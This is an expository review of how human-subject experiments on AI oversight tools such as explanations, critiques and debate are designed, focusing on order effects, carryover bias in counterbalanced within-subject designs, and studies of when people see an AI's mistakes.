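# Order effects and carryover in human tests of AI explanations and other oversight tools

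## How explanations and other oversight tools are tested on people

An oversight tool is anything a person receives to help them judge an AI system's output or behaviour, such as an explanation of a model's prediction, a written critique of an AI's answer, or a debate between two AI systems. To test a tool, researchers compare how people judge an AI with and without it. Many of these experiments put each participant through both conditions, which saves money and makes the comparison more precise but also lets the order of the conditions affect the result. An order effect is any change in people's responses caused by when they see something. People may improve with practice, get tired, or carry what they learned in one condition into the next.

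### The tools

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) counts any information that helps users understand an AI model as an explanation. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan. One method lists the features of the application that mattered most to the prediction, such as income or time in the current job. Another retrieves similar past applicants. A third gives a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the model to predict repayment. These are all "local" explanations because they concern a single prediction, whereas "global" explanations describe how the model behaves overall.

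A critique points out possible flaws in an AI's output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which answer is right.

### What the studies measure

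A test of explanations might ask 40 people to approve or reject loan applications. In the control condition, they see each application with a model's prediction of whether the applicant will repay. In the explanation condition, they also see a list of the features that mattered most to the prediction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which participants decided on 12 loan applications with an AI recommendation and, depending on their condition, an explanation.

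The obvious outcome to measure is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found this measure in 16 of them. However, people who use the advice very differently can have the same accuracy. Suppose a participant sees 20 applications and the model is right about 15. The participant follows 13 of the 15 right predictions and rejects 2 of the 5 wrong ones. That makes 15 correct decisions, or 75%, the same score as someone who copied the model every time.

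Researchers therefore measure reliance separately for right and wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The participant in the example accepted wrong advice in 3 of 5 cases, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected right advice in 2 of 15, an under-reliance rate of 13%. The copier's rates are 100% and 0%.

These figures also can't show whether the advice changed a person's answer, because someone who agrees with a correct prediction may have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore decided once without the advice and then had a chance to revise. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). Some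 debate experiments follow the same pattern. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, measured how accurately human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after the debate.

Studies also measure whether people understand the model. In a simulatability test, participants see new applications without the model's predictions and have to predict what it will output. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even where the model is wrong about the applicant. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, lists this task as "forward simulation" among the most prominent tests of understanding. In related tasks, people identify which features the model uses or predict how a change in one feature would change its prediction.

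Finally, researchers ask people to rate how far they trust a system and how well they understand it. Ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for behavioural measures. Rong and colleagues note that what people believe they understand often differs from what they can show they understand, and that some users say they trust a model but do not follow its suggestions. Ratings are also easier to shift by changing the comparisons available to a person, which matters when the same person sees several conditions.

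### Three ways to assign people to conditions

In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one of the conditions being compared. The researchers would randomly assign 20 of the 40 people to the explanation condition and the other 20 to the control condition, then compare the two groups. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used this design for the human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person evaluated a single debate, so that one debate could not affect the judgment of another.

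In a within-subject design, each participant goes through two or more of the conditions. All 40 people would judge one set of loans with the explanation and another set without it. Each stage that a participant spends in a single condition is called a period.

A mixed design combines between-person and within-person comparisons. The researchers might give 20 people feature lists and the other 20 similar past cases, and have everyone work both with and without their kind of explanation. They would then compare the two explanation methods between groups, and compare each person's work with and without an explanation.

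Between-subject designs are the most common of the three in the survey by Rong and colleagues, but within-subject designs have a strong appeal because they control for differences between people. In a between-subject study, one group may by chance contain more people who are good at judging loans, which makes the groups harder to compare. In a within-subject study, each participant serves "as his own control", a phrase quoted in *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976), a classic article on choosing between the designs.

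An invented example shows how much testing everyone in both conditions can help. Suppose that people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that luck in any set of 20 applications adds another 10, and that the explanation helps everyone equally. With 40 people split into two groups, the standard error of the estimated effect (roughly, how far it typically strays from the truth by chance) is about 4.5 points. If all 40 people do both conditions, subtracting one of each person's scores from the other removes the differences in skill, and the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. A between-subject study would need 160 people to match that. Using everyone twice halves the number of people needed, and removing the differences in skill halves it again. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) reports a range that starts at this fourfold difference.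 In certain cases, it finds, a between-subject design needs four to eight times as many people to reach acceptable statistical power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a real effect.

Recruiting enough people for separate groups is a matter of budget when the participants are online volunteers, but when they are specialists it can determine whether a study happens at all. Rong and colleagues mention one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists, too few to split into two useful groups.

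Testing each person under more than one condition requires extra assumptions. List names three: everyone stays to the end, outcomes do not change merely because time has passed, and the effect of one condition does not persist into the next. People usually stay to the end of an hour-long laboratory session, but the other two assumptions are harder to satisfy.

### Practice, fatigue, carryover and contrast

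Four different problems can arise when people work through several conditions, and writers often group them together. *Experimental Design*, a textbook chapter from Kwantlen Polytechnic University (KPU), classes practice and fatigue as types of carryover. Greenwald discusses practice separately but concedes that it is strictly a form of carryover. It is more helpful to use "carryover" in a narrower sense that excludes practice and fatigue, because the usual remedy works for only some of the four problems.

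Practice is improvement from doing the task. In the loan study, people gradually learn how to read an application and what level of debt is alarming, so they do better in the second period. Participants in such experiments often have much room to improve because they start with little experience. In the loan experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants rated their experience with such tasks at 1.83 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

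Fatigue has the opposite effect from practice. After 20 applications, some people start to skim and accept the model's prediction because that takes the least effort, so their accuracy falls in the second period. Practice and fatigue can both produce a period effect, which is a change between periods that is the same whichever condition came first.

Carryover, in the narrower sense, is the effect of an earlier condition on responses in a later one. Suppose the explanations show that the model relies heavily on time in the current job and so misjudges people who have just become self-employed. A participant who notices this in the first period still knows it in the second, when the explanations are no longer shown. Their control score therefore includes some of the benefit of the explanations, unlike the control score of someone who starts in the control condition.

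A contrast effect is a change in a rating that occurs because the participant can compare the conditions. A person who sees only the bare predictions may rate their trust in the system 4 out of 7. After working with the version with explanations, the same person might rate the bare version 3 because it now seems incomplete, even if their skill at judging loans hasn't changed. Seeing both versions also makes it easier to guess what the researchers hope to find, as KPU points out, and some participants will answer accordingly.

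Ratings from people who saw only one condition are not necessarily accurate. KPU describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another group to rate 221, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum interpreted this to mean that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Two groups that rate two AI systems separately may also be judging them by different standards.

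### What counterbalancing does

Suppose accuracy in the loan study is 70% without an explanation, the explanation adds 4 points, and practice adds 6 points in the second period. If all 40 people take the control condition first, they score 70% and then 80%. The explanation appears to add 10 points, but 6 of them come from practice.

Some researchers accept the risk of order effects. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) reports a study in which 32 people negotiated with an AI, and all of them completed the baseline tasks before they received a decision-support display. The researchers defended this fixed order as the more rigorous choice for their question. A gain measured this way still includes whatever people learned during the baseline tasks.

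The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means giving different participants the conditions in different orders, so that each condition appears equally often in each position. With two conditions there are two orders. In the loan study, 20 people would start with the explanation and 20 would start without it:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Explanation minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control first | Control: 70% | Explanation: 80% | +10 points |
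| Explanation first | Explanation: 74% | Control: 76% | −2 points |
| Average of the groups | | | +4 points |

Either group alone gives a wrong estimate of the explanation's effect, and in one group the explanation even appears to do harm, but the average of the two estimates is correct. If the explanation adds *e* points and practice adds *p*, the difference is *e* + *p* in the control-first group and *e* − *p* in the explanation-first group, so the average is *e* whatever *p* is. This also holds for fatigue, which makes *p* negative.

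The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of conditions, from 6 for three conditions to 120 for five, so researchers often use a balanced subset. They may also need to balance more than one factor. In the experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people checked the work of AI agents either at intermediate steps or at the end. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the three task domains and of the two ways of checking, and varied the step at which the agent's error occurred.

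Counterbalancing cancels order effects only if both groups gain or lose the same amount between periods. That may not hold in the loan study, because people who start with the explanation may learn something about the model that they use in the control period, while people who start without it have no equivalent lesson to carry over. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give a similar example in which a prompt in the first session teaches people a new way to solve problems and so changes how they approach the problems in the second. They stress that researchers usually cannot verify in advance that the effects of the two orders are symmetric. Greenwald had called counterbalancing "only partially adequate" because the interference may run in only one direction. Recruiting more people reduces chance error but does not reduce this distortion.

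Contrast effects can survive counterbalancing too. Suppose people who see only one version rate their trust at 4 without the explanation and 5 with it, a difference of 1. If seeing the other version first lowers the rating without the explanation to 3 and raises the rating with it to 6, the control-first group shows a difference of 6 − 4 and the explanation-first group a difference of 5 − 3. Both differences are 2, so averaging across the two orders also gives 2 instead of 1.

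## What a within-subject comparison estimates when the first condition leaves a trace

If one condition carries over more than the other, a counterbalanced study gives a biased estimate, and the size of the bias can be found with a short calculation. Liu and Zhang (2026) do this calculation for survey experiments in political science in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, and the same algebra applies to tests of oversight tools.

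### The two-period model

The model covers an experiment with a tool condition, a control condition and two periods. Liu and Zhang write the score of person *i* in period *t* as

Yᵢₜ(d₁, d₂) = πᵢₜ + dₜτᵢ + (t − 1)δᵢ(d₁)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d₁ and d₂ are the conditions in periods 1 and 2, with 1 for the tool and 0 for the control. People who start with the tool have the sequence (1, 0), and people who start with the control have (0, 1). dₜ is the condition in period *t*.
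- πᵢₜ is the person's baseline, the score they would get in period *t* without the tool and without any carryover. It can differ between the periods, so it absorbs practice and fatigue.
- τᵢ is the effect of the tool on that person.
- δᵢ(d₁) is the carryover from the first condition, which can be positive or negative. The factor (t − 1) is 0 in period 1 and 1 in period 2, so carryover affects only the second score.

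The effects may vary from person to person, but the results depend only on averages. Let π₁ and π₂ be the average baselines in the two periods, τ the average effect of the tool, δ₀ the average carryover from the control condition and δ₁ the average carryover from the tool condition. The two groups then have these average scores:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control first | π₁ | π₂ + τ + δ₀ |
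| Tool first | π₁ + τ | π₂ + δ₁ |

Random assignment makes the averages π₁, π₂ and τ the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. In period 1, the tool group's average minus the control group's is (π₁ + τ) − π₁ = τ. The first-period estimate, which uses only each person's first condition, therefore gives the true effect.

In period 2 the groups have swapped conditions, so the difference is now (π₂ + τ + δ₀) − (π₂ + δ₁) = τ + δ₀ − δ₁. Liu and Zhang call δ₀ − δ₁ the carryover gap and write it as δ, so the period 2 difference is τ + δ.

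The pooled estimate averages the results from the two periods, ½(τ + τ + δ) = τ + δ/2, so it is wrong by half the carryover gap.

Comparing each person's two scores gives the same result. The tool score minus the control score averages τ + (π₂ − π₁) + δ₀ in the control-first group and τ − (π₂ − π₁) − δ₁ in the tool-first group. Averaging the two groups' differences removes the change in the baseline, as it did the practice effect earlier, but it removes the carryover terms only if δ₀ and δ₁ are equal.

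Carryover therefore does not bias the pooled estimate as long as the average carryover from the two conditions is equal. This holds even if that average is 20 points and some people carry over far more than others.

### A worked example

Suppose people in the loan study judge 60% of applications correctly without explanations and 70% with them, so the true effect is 10 points. People who start with explanations score 6 points higher in the second condition than they otherwise would, because they remember what they learned about the model's weaknesses. People who start without explanations score 2 points higher in the second condition, because they work out a little about the model from its predictions alone. Practice and fatigue have no other effect.

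| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control first | Control: 60% | Explanation: 72% |
| Explanation first | Explanation: 70% | Control: 66% |
| Explanation minus control | +10 points | +6 points |

The carryover gap is 2 − 6 = −4 points, which lowers the second-period effect to 6 points and the pooled estimate to 8. The study therefore understates the benefit of the explanations by a fifth. If starting without explanations had also raised second-period scores by 6 points, those scores would have been 76% with explanations and 66% without, and the pooled estimate would have been the correct 10.

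The understatement grows as more of the benefit lasts. If the explanations worked entirely by teaching a lesson that people kept in full, and the control condition taught nothing, the gap would be −10. Both groups would score 70% in the second period, and the pooled estimate would be 5 points, half the true effect.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose people come to depend on the explanations and do 4 points worse without them than if they had never seen them, while starting in the control condition has no lasting effect. The gap is then +4, and the pooled estimate is 12. Ho and Min give an extreme example in which people who stop taking an invented opioid painkiller suffer withdrawal pain during their placebo period, while people who start on the placebo carry nothing over. In their story the regulator concludes that the drug increases pain, but by the formula above the error would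 favour the drug, because the withdrawal pain is recorded as pain under the placebo.

### Where a gap comes from

Carryover is likely to differ between conditions when one gives people something that the other does not. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015) explains this for crossover trials, medical studies in which patients receive several treatments in turn. People who start on a placebo are unlikely to carry anything into the second period. People who start on an active drug may still feel its effect after they switch to the placebo, which then seems to work. A comparison between explanations and no explanations has the same imbalance.

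Medical researchers often insert a washout, a gap between periods that lets the first treatment wear off. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, point out that a washout does little when the first treatment has changed how people behave. They discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which girls and young women aged 16 to 21 used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill, in one order or the other. The ring takes no effort for a month after insertion, so participants who got used to it might find a daily pill especially burdensome, and a pause between the two products would hardly change this. A pause would also have left them without protection, so the trial had no treatment-free washout. What people learn from an explanation is more like a habit than a drug in the bloodstream, and there is no obvious interval after which they will have forgotten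 it.

Ho and Min distinguish two ways the first condition can affect the second score. Direct carryover affects the later score itself, as when a participant remembers that the model misjudges newly self-employed people. Indirect carryover works through a change in the person. In Ho and Min's example, people who take the diabetes drug Ozempic exercise more, and this keeps lowering their blood sugar after they switch to the control condition. In the loan study, long explanations might tire people, who would then pay less attention in the second period.

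The distinction matters because researchers can in principle correct for indirect carryover if they measure the characteristic that changed. Ho and Min simulated studies with 1,000 people in which the first condition altered such a characteristic. The estimates were correct when the analysis adjusted for it properly. Without the adjustment, the error grew with the size of the change. In a real study of explanations, researchers would have to measure something like attention at the start of the second period and know how it affects accuracy. The first-period score may seem an obvious substitute, but Ho and Min warn against adjusting for it. That score depends on both the first condition and the person's ability, so adjusting for it can create a new bias.

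### Outcomes that the study never observes

Researchers could measure what the first condition left behind by comparing people who are in the same condition in period 2 but had different conditions in period 1. A counterbalanced study has no such people, because everyone switches. Ho and Min note that the second-period outcomes Y(0, 0) (no explanations in either period) and Y(1, 1) (explanations in both) never occur. They define carryover relative to people who join the study fresh in the second period, and a counterbalanced study has none of those either.

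Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, prove that without added assumptions, the two-sequence design has an unbiased estimator only for the first-period effect. The second-period effect and the carryover also become estimable if the study adds two groups that each stay in one condition throughout.

The loan study shows why the assumptions matter. Average accuracy was 60% without explanations and 70% with them in the first period, and 66% and 72% in the second. So far, we have attributed the second-period gains to carryover, 6 points from explanations and 2 from the control condition. But the averages would be the same if nothing carried over and practice added 6 points to accuracy without explanations and only 2 points to accuracy with them. Practice could have this uneven effect if explanations help less once people know the task. The effect of the explanations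 would then really fall from 10 points to 6.

The pooled estimate of 8 points is too low if the first story is true. If the second is true, it is the correct average of the two effects over the session. Shi and Ye show that pooling estimates this average when there is no carryover. Adding participants would make the four averages more precise, but it would not show which story is true. Ho and Min therefore list a separate assumption for these designs, that any change over time is the same with and without the tool.

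### Testing for carryover first

One safeguard is to check whether the two periods agree. Researchers subtract the first-period estimate from the second-period estimate to estimate the gap δ, then test whether the difference is significantly different from zero. If it isn't, they pool the periods; otherwise, they report only the first-period estimate.

This two-step procedure dates to James Grizzle's 1965 work and was standard in drug trials for years. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, recalls that when he joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had written a macro that ran it automatically. Statisticians knew the carryover test had little power, so they generally ran it at the 10% significance level.

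The test is weak because the gap estimate, unlike the pooled estimate, does not remove differences in skill. It compares the groups on the total of each person's two scores, and a person's skill counts twice in that total. In the loan study, the average totals are 60 + 72 = 132 for the control-first group and 70 + 66 = 136 for the explanation-first group, which gives the gap of −4.

With 40 people and the same spread of skill and luck as in the earlier example, the standard error of the gap is about 7.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the pooled estimate and 4.5 for the first-period estimate. A test at the 5% level would detect the 4-point gap in about 8% of such studies, when it would give a positive result in 5% even if there were no gap. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require nearly 1,200 people. Using only the first period, 63 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the explanations'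 10-point effect.

Liu and Zhang prove a general version of this. The carryover test has less power than the first-period test of the tool's effect if people who score high in one period tend to score high in the other, and if the gap is no larger than the effect. The first condition is nearly always met. The second is plausible when carryover is what remains of the tool's benefit as it fades, but it could fail if losing the tool did serious harm, as in the opioid example. When both conditions hold, a study large enough for a trustworthy carryover test could have detected the effect without pooling the two periods.

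Liu and Zhang illustrate the difference in power with a survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston. The experiment measured support for government spending on a three-point scale, and the two conditions described the spending as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". With 453 respondents, a comparison of first-period answers had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 scale points, while the carryover test could detect only gaps of at least 0.34 points with the same power. Liu and Zhang then created an artificial gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one of the two groups. The carryover test remained non-significant, so a researcher who used it to decide whether to pool the two periods would have pooled the altered data.

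Comparing the periods by eye is no better. Ho and Min note that two estimates can differ by chance even without bias, and can agree despite carryover because chance or a second bias masks it.

### What the two-step procedure does to the reported uncertainty

The procedure has low power, and it also makes the reported confidence intervals too narrow. The coverage of a method is the percentage of its intervals that contain the true effect over many repetitions of the study. For valid 95% intervals, the coverage is 95%.

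Using the variances from the "welfare" experiment, Liu and Zhang calculate that the two-step procedure's intervals contain the true effect 92.4% of the time when there is no carryover gap, but only 43.3% of the time when the gap is 0.19 points. The test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.34 points.

The shortfall occurs even with no gap, when both estimates are correct on average, because the test and the first-period estimate use the same data. When chance pushes the first-period estimate far from the truth, the two periods disagree and the carryover test is more likely to be significant. The researcher then discards the pooled estimate and reports the first-period estimate in the studies where it is furthest off. In the loan study, with no gap and a test at the 5% level, one study in 20 would switch to the first-period estimate by mistake. Liu and Zhang's formula implies that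 the reported interval would contain the true effect in slightly less than half of those studies.

They also prove that, with no gap, coverage falls below 95% exactly when pooling is more precise than using the first period alone, which is when a researcher has a reason to pool.

The statistician Peter Freeman had shown most of this in 1989 under narrower assumptions. In one of his cases, nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true value 91.7% of the time when there was no gap and 56% of the time at worst. In another, the procedure could report a nonexistent effect in just over half of all studies. Liu and Zhang's formula reproduces his figures and extends them to groups of unequal size and to scores that are not normally distributed.

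Researchers nevertheless kept using the procedure. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* (2018), a drug trial in people with Alzheimer's disease, applied it separately to each outcome. The carryover test was significant for a simple calculation task, so the researchers analysed only the first period of that task. It was not significant for a number location task or a letter cancellation task, so they analysed both periods of those. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complained that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper and argued again that nobody should use it.

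In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn compares the carryover test to medical screening. He remarks that no medical statistician would accept that screening for a disease is beneficial without asking how often the test misses cases, how often it raises false alarms, how common the disease is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. He concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. This is a problem for studies of explanations, because a washout is least likely to remove what people have learned.

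### Why a larger sample does not rescue pooling

If a researcher skips the test and always pools, a larger sample brings the pooled estimate closer to τ + δ/2, and the confidence interval narrows around that value instead of around τ.

In the loan study, the pooled estimate is 2 points too low on average, however many people take part. With 40 people, the interval extends about 4.4 points to either side, wide enough to contain the true effect of 10 points in about 85% of studies. With 400 people, it extends 1.4 points, so a typical interval runs from 6.6 to 9.4, and only about 19% of studies produce an interval that contains the true effect. With 1,000 people, fewer than 1% do.

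Liu and Zhang simulated the two-step procedure with a fixed gap of 0.119 scale points, taken from another survey experiment. As the sample grew, coverage first fell to about 37%, because the intervals narrowed while the test still usually missed the gap. Coverage later recovered to 95%, but only because the test could now detect the gap almost every time. With 2,879 people, the procedure reported the first-period estimate in more than 99% of simulations, so the second-period data almost never contributed to the reported estimate.

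### How large a gap would overturn the result

Since the study can't establish that the gap is zero, Liu and Zhang propose calculating how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Their calculation starts from the pooled estimate and its standard error. Dividing the first by the second gives the *t* statistic, and an effect is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

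If the true gap were δ, the corrected estimate would be the pooled estimate minus δ/2. For a positive pooled estimate, the correction removes significance once the corrected estimate falls to 1.96 standard errors. Solving for δ and dividing by the pooled estimate gives the smallest gap that would do this:

smallest gap ÷ pooled estimate = 2(1 − 1.96/|t|)

For *t* = 3, this ratio is 2(1 − 0.653) = 0.69, so a carryover gap 0.69 times the pooled estimate would be enough to make the result non-significant. For *t* = 6, it is 2(1 − 0.327) = 1.35, so the gap would have to be about a third larger than the pooled estimate. If the pooled estimate were 8 points, the two thresholds would be about 5.5 and 10.8 points. The ratio approaches 2 as *t* grows, because a gap twice the pooled estimate would mean that the true effect is zero.

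Only a gap with the same sign as the estimate can remove significance in this way. For a tool that appears to help, the gap must be positive, meaning that carryover from the control condition is greater than carryover from the tool. This could happen if people became dependent on the tool, or if they learned more working alone than with help. If people learn something lasting from the tool, the gap is negative and the true effect is larger than the pooled estimate. In the loan study, the pooled estimate is 8 and *t* is about 3.6, so only a gap of about +7 points or more would overturn the finding that explanations help. The actual gap is −4, which makes that finding more secure.

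Liu and Zhang apply the formula only to significant results, arguing that only these need defending. Their reanalysis of published survey experiments found most such results robust. But a test of an oversight tool often matters because it finds no benefit, and a negative gap can produce that finding by shrinking the estimate of a real effect. The formula also works for nonsignificant results. Suppose the pooled estimate in the loan study were 3 points with a standard error of 2.24 (*t* = 1.34, not significant). The formula then gives −0.92, or −2.8 points. If the explanations left 2.8 points more behind than the control condition did, the corrected estimate would be significant. A conclusion that these explanations do not help would therefore be fragile. The same carryover would not threaten a conclusion that they help, because correcting for it raises the estimate.

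The calculation addresses only whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, not how large it is. A result can pass that test easily while its confidence interval misses the true value. With 1,000 people, the pooled estimate in the loan study would have a *t* of about 18, so its sign would be reliable, but its confidence interval would almost never contain the true effect of 10 points.

### Whether to use these designs at all

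Ho and Min agree with Liu and Zhang that pooling is correct only if average carryover is equal across the two orders, and that researchers cannot verify this from the study alone. But Ho and Min do not recommend counterbalanced within-subject designs for estimating average effects, because researchers can rarely know in advance that the assumptions hold. They offer guidance for cases where practical constraints leave no alternative, such as a very small population. Liu and Zhang endorse the designs, provided that researchers use knowledge of the subject to argue that the difference in average carryover should be close to zero, and report how large it could be without changing their conclusion.

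Part of the disagreement is about what the study is for. If researchers only need to know whether a tool helps, a somewhat biased estimate can serve them better. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* cites a 1986 rule from Andrew Willan and Joseph Pater. Pooling both periods has more power than using the first alone if carryover, as a proportion of the tool's effect, is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. In the loan study ρ is 0.5, so the limit is 1, and carryover is only 0.4 times the effect. Shi and Ye add that carryover that shrinks the estimate makes a useful tool harder to detect but does not raise the risk of declaring a useless one helpful. Carryover that inflates the estimate does raise that risk.

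In a small study, the pooled estimate can even be closer to the true effect than the first-period estimate. With 40 people in the loan study, the pooled estimate typically misses by about 3 points, counting both bias and chance error, while the first-period estimate misses by about 4.5. The two are equally accurate at 150 people, and the first-period estimate is closer in larger studies. Researchers cannot find this crossover point without knowing the gap, but the example shows why they might reasonably choose differently for a study of a dozen radiologists than for an online study of a thousand volunteers.

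Liu and Zhang also point out that collecting a second period does not affect the first-period data, so a researcher who comes to doubt the pooled estimate can still report the first-period estimate, though with wider intervals. This answers much of Ho and Min's objection when there are enough participants for the first period to be informative. It helps less when groups are very small, which is the main reason for choosing a within-subject design.

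The assumption of equal carryover is fairly plausible when the conditions are two wordings of a survey question, since each respondent reads one short phrase and then another. It is harder to defend when one condition supplies information about a model and the other withholds it. A comparison of two explanation methods falls in between, because both supply information but participants may retain more from one than from the other.

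Unequal carryover can also lead researchers to rank tools incorrectly. Suppose they test two explanation methods, each against a control condition that has no carryover. The first method has a true effect of 10 points, and people who use it first still score 8 points higher in the control condition afterwards. The second has a true effect of 8 points and no carryover. The pooled estimates are then 6 and 8, so the weaker method appears better. Both results could be highly significant and pass Liu and Zhang's sensitivity analysis. To rank the methods correctly, researchers would need either the first-period estimates or separate evidence about how much people retain from each method.

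## Experiments that change the order of cases or the length of the session

Carryover occurs between conditions, but the order of cases can also matter within a single condition. Two people may use the same tool on the same 20 loan applications and still judge the model differently, because one saw its mistakes at the start and the other saw them at the end. A primacy effect occurs when earlier information weighs more, and a recency effect when later information does. Researchers test for these effects by changing only the order of the cases.

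### Mistakes early or late

The strongest evidence of primacy comes from *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), in which university students had 30 cooking videos and a tool that could search them for activities such as peeling an onion. The students had to decide whether the kitchen staff followed each of nine rules, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. Four rules involved things the tool recognised reliably, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. The remaining rule, in the middle of the list, was an attention check.

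The analysis covered 110 people, of whom 57 started with the tool's strengths and 53 with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each search result, what the model had detected in them and with what confidence.

People who saw the tool's strengths first answered more of the rules incorrectly. Nourani and colleagues plotted the error rates without stating the averages, but their test statistic implies a gap of about half a standard deviation, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors. Explanations did not significantly change the error rate, and there was no evidence that they narrowed the gap between the two orders. The researchers concluded that a good first impression led people to rely on the tool even where it was wrong.

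Starting with the weaknesses had a drawback too. When people estimated after the task how accurately the tool detected particular items, those who had started with the weaknesses underestimated its accuracy more than the others did on the items it handled well. The tool's actual accuracy on those items was above 92%, according to an earlier report of the experiment, *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020). A recency effect would have produced the opposite result, because the people who started with the weaknesses had just finished four rules on which the tool worked well.

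The evidence for over-reliance is less direct. The researchers inferred it from the errors and from people's reports of how much they had used the explanations, and did not count how often people accepted a wrong search result. People who started with the strengths reported using the explanations more, but that comparison treats 162 ratings from 54 people as independent, so it is less certain than it looks. The number of searches per rule did not differ significantly between the orders. Fatigue could also explain some of the errors, because people who started with the strengths reached the rules where the tool was unreliable in the second half of a 20-minute task.

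Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found no significant effect of order on trust. Their 153 online participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% across rounds for one group, fell from 90% to 70% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. About half of the participants also corrected the boxes and believed that the system learned from their corrections between rounds.

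People noticed the trend, which accounted for about 40% of the variation in their ratings of how the system had changed. But their trust at the end did not differ significantly between the three groups, although correcting the boxes lowered it. The study could have missed a moderate effect. With about 51 people per group, a comparison of rising with falling accuracy had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the size of the gap in the kitchen study.

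*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments on a similar task, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box showing where the model had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and the box was in the right place in 60% of them. For one group the model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model had been updated, and all three groups saw the same second session, in which the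 model's accuracy was 60%.

Feedback accuracy was the share of the face that the participant's final box covered, and agreement was the overlap between that box and the model's. Both run from 0 to 1. The trust score averaged four ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Worse model first | Constant | Better model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
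| Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second experiment, second session** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement, all images | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trust | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Overall feedback accuracy and trust barely differed between the groups. The largest gap in trust was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in both experiments. The one clear order effect was that people who saw most of the mistakes early agreed less with wrong boxes on difficult images, by 0.05. Someone who corrected every box perfectly would still score 0.125 for agreement, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. Measured from that baseline, this group's agreement was a little over half that of the other groups. If the reported spreads describe differences between people, the gap is about half a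 standard deviation, similar to the one in the kitchen study. However, it concerns only 8 of the 40 images.

Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, but the timing of the images could also explain it. The group with rising accuracy saw six of the eight difficult wrong boxes in the first half, while the group with falling accuracy saw only two. That group therefore judged most of these boxes after a run of mostly correct ones, which may have made them less watchful at that moment. The second experiment is a cleaner test of whether an early impression lasts, because everyone judged the same images in the same positions in the second session. Agreement in that session did not differ significantly between groups.

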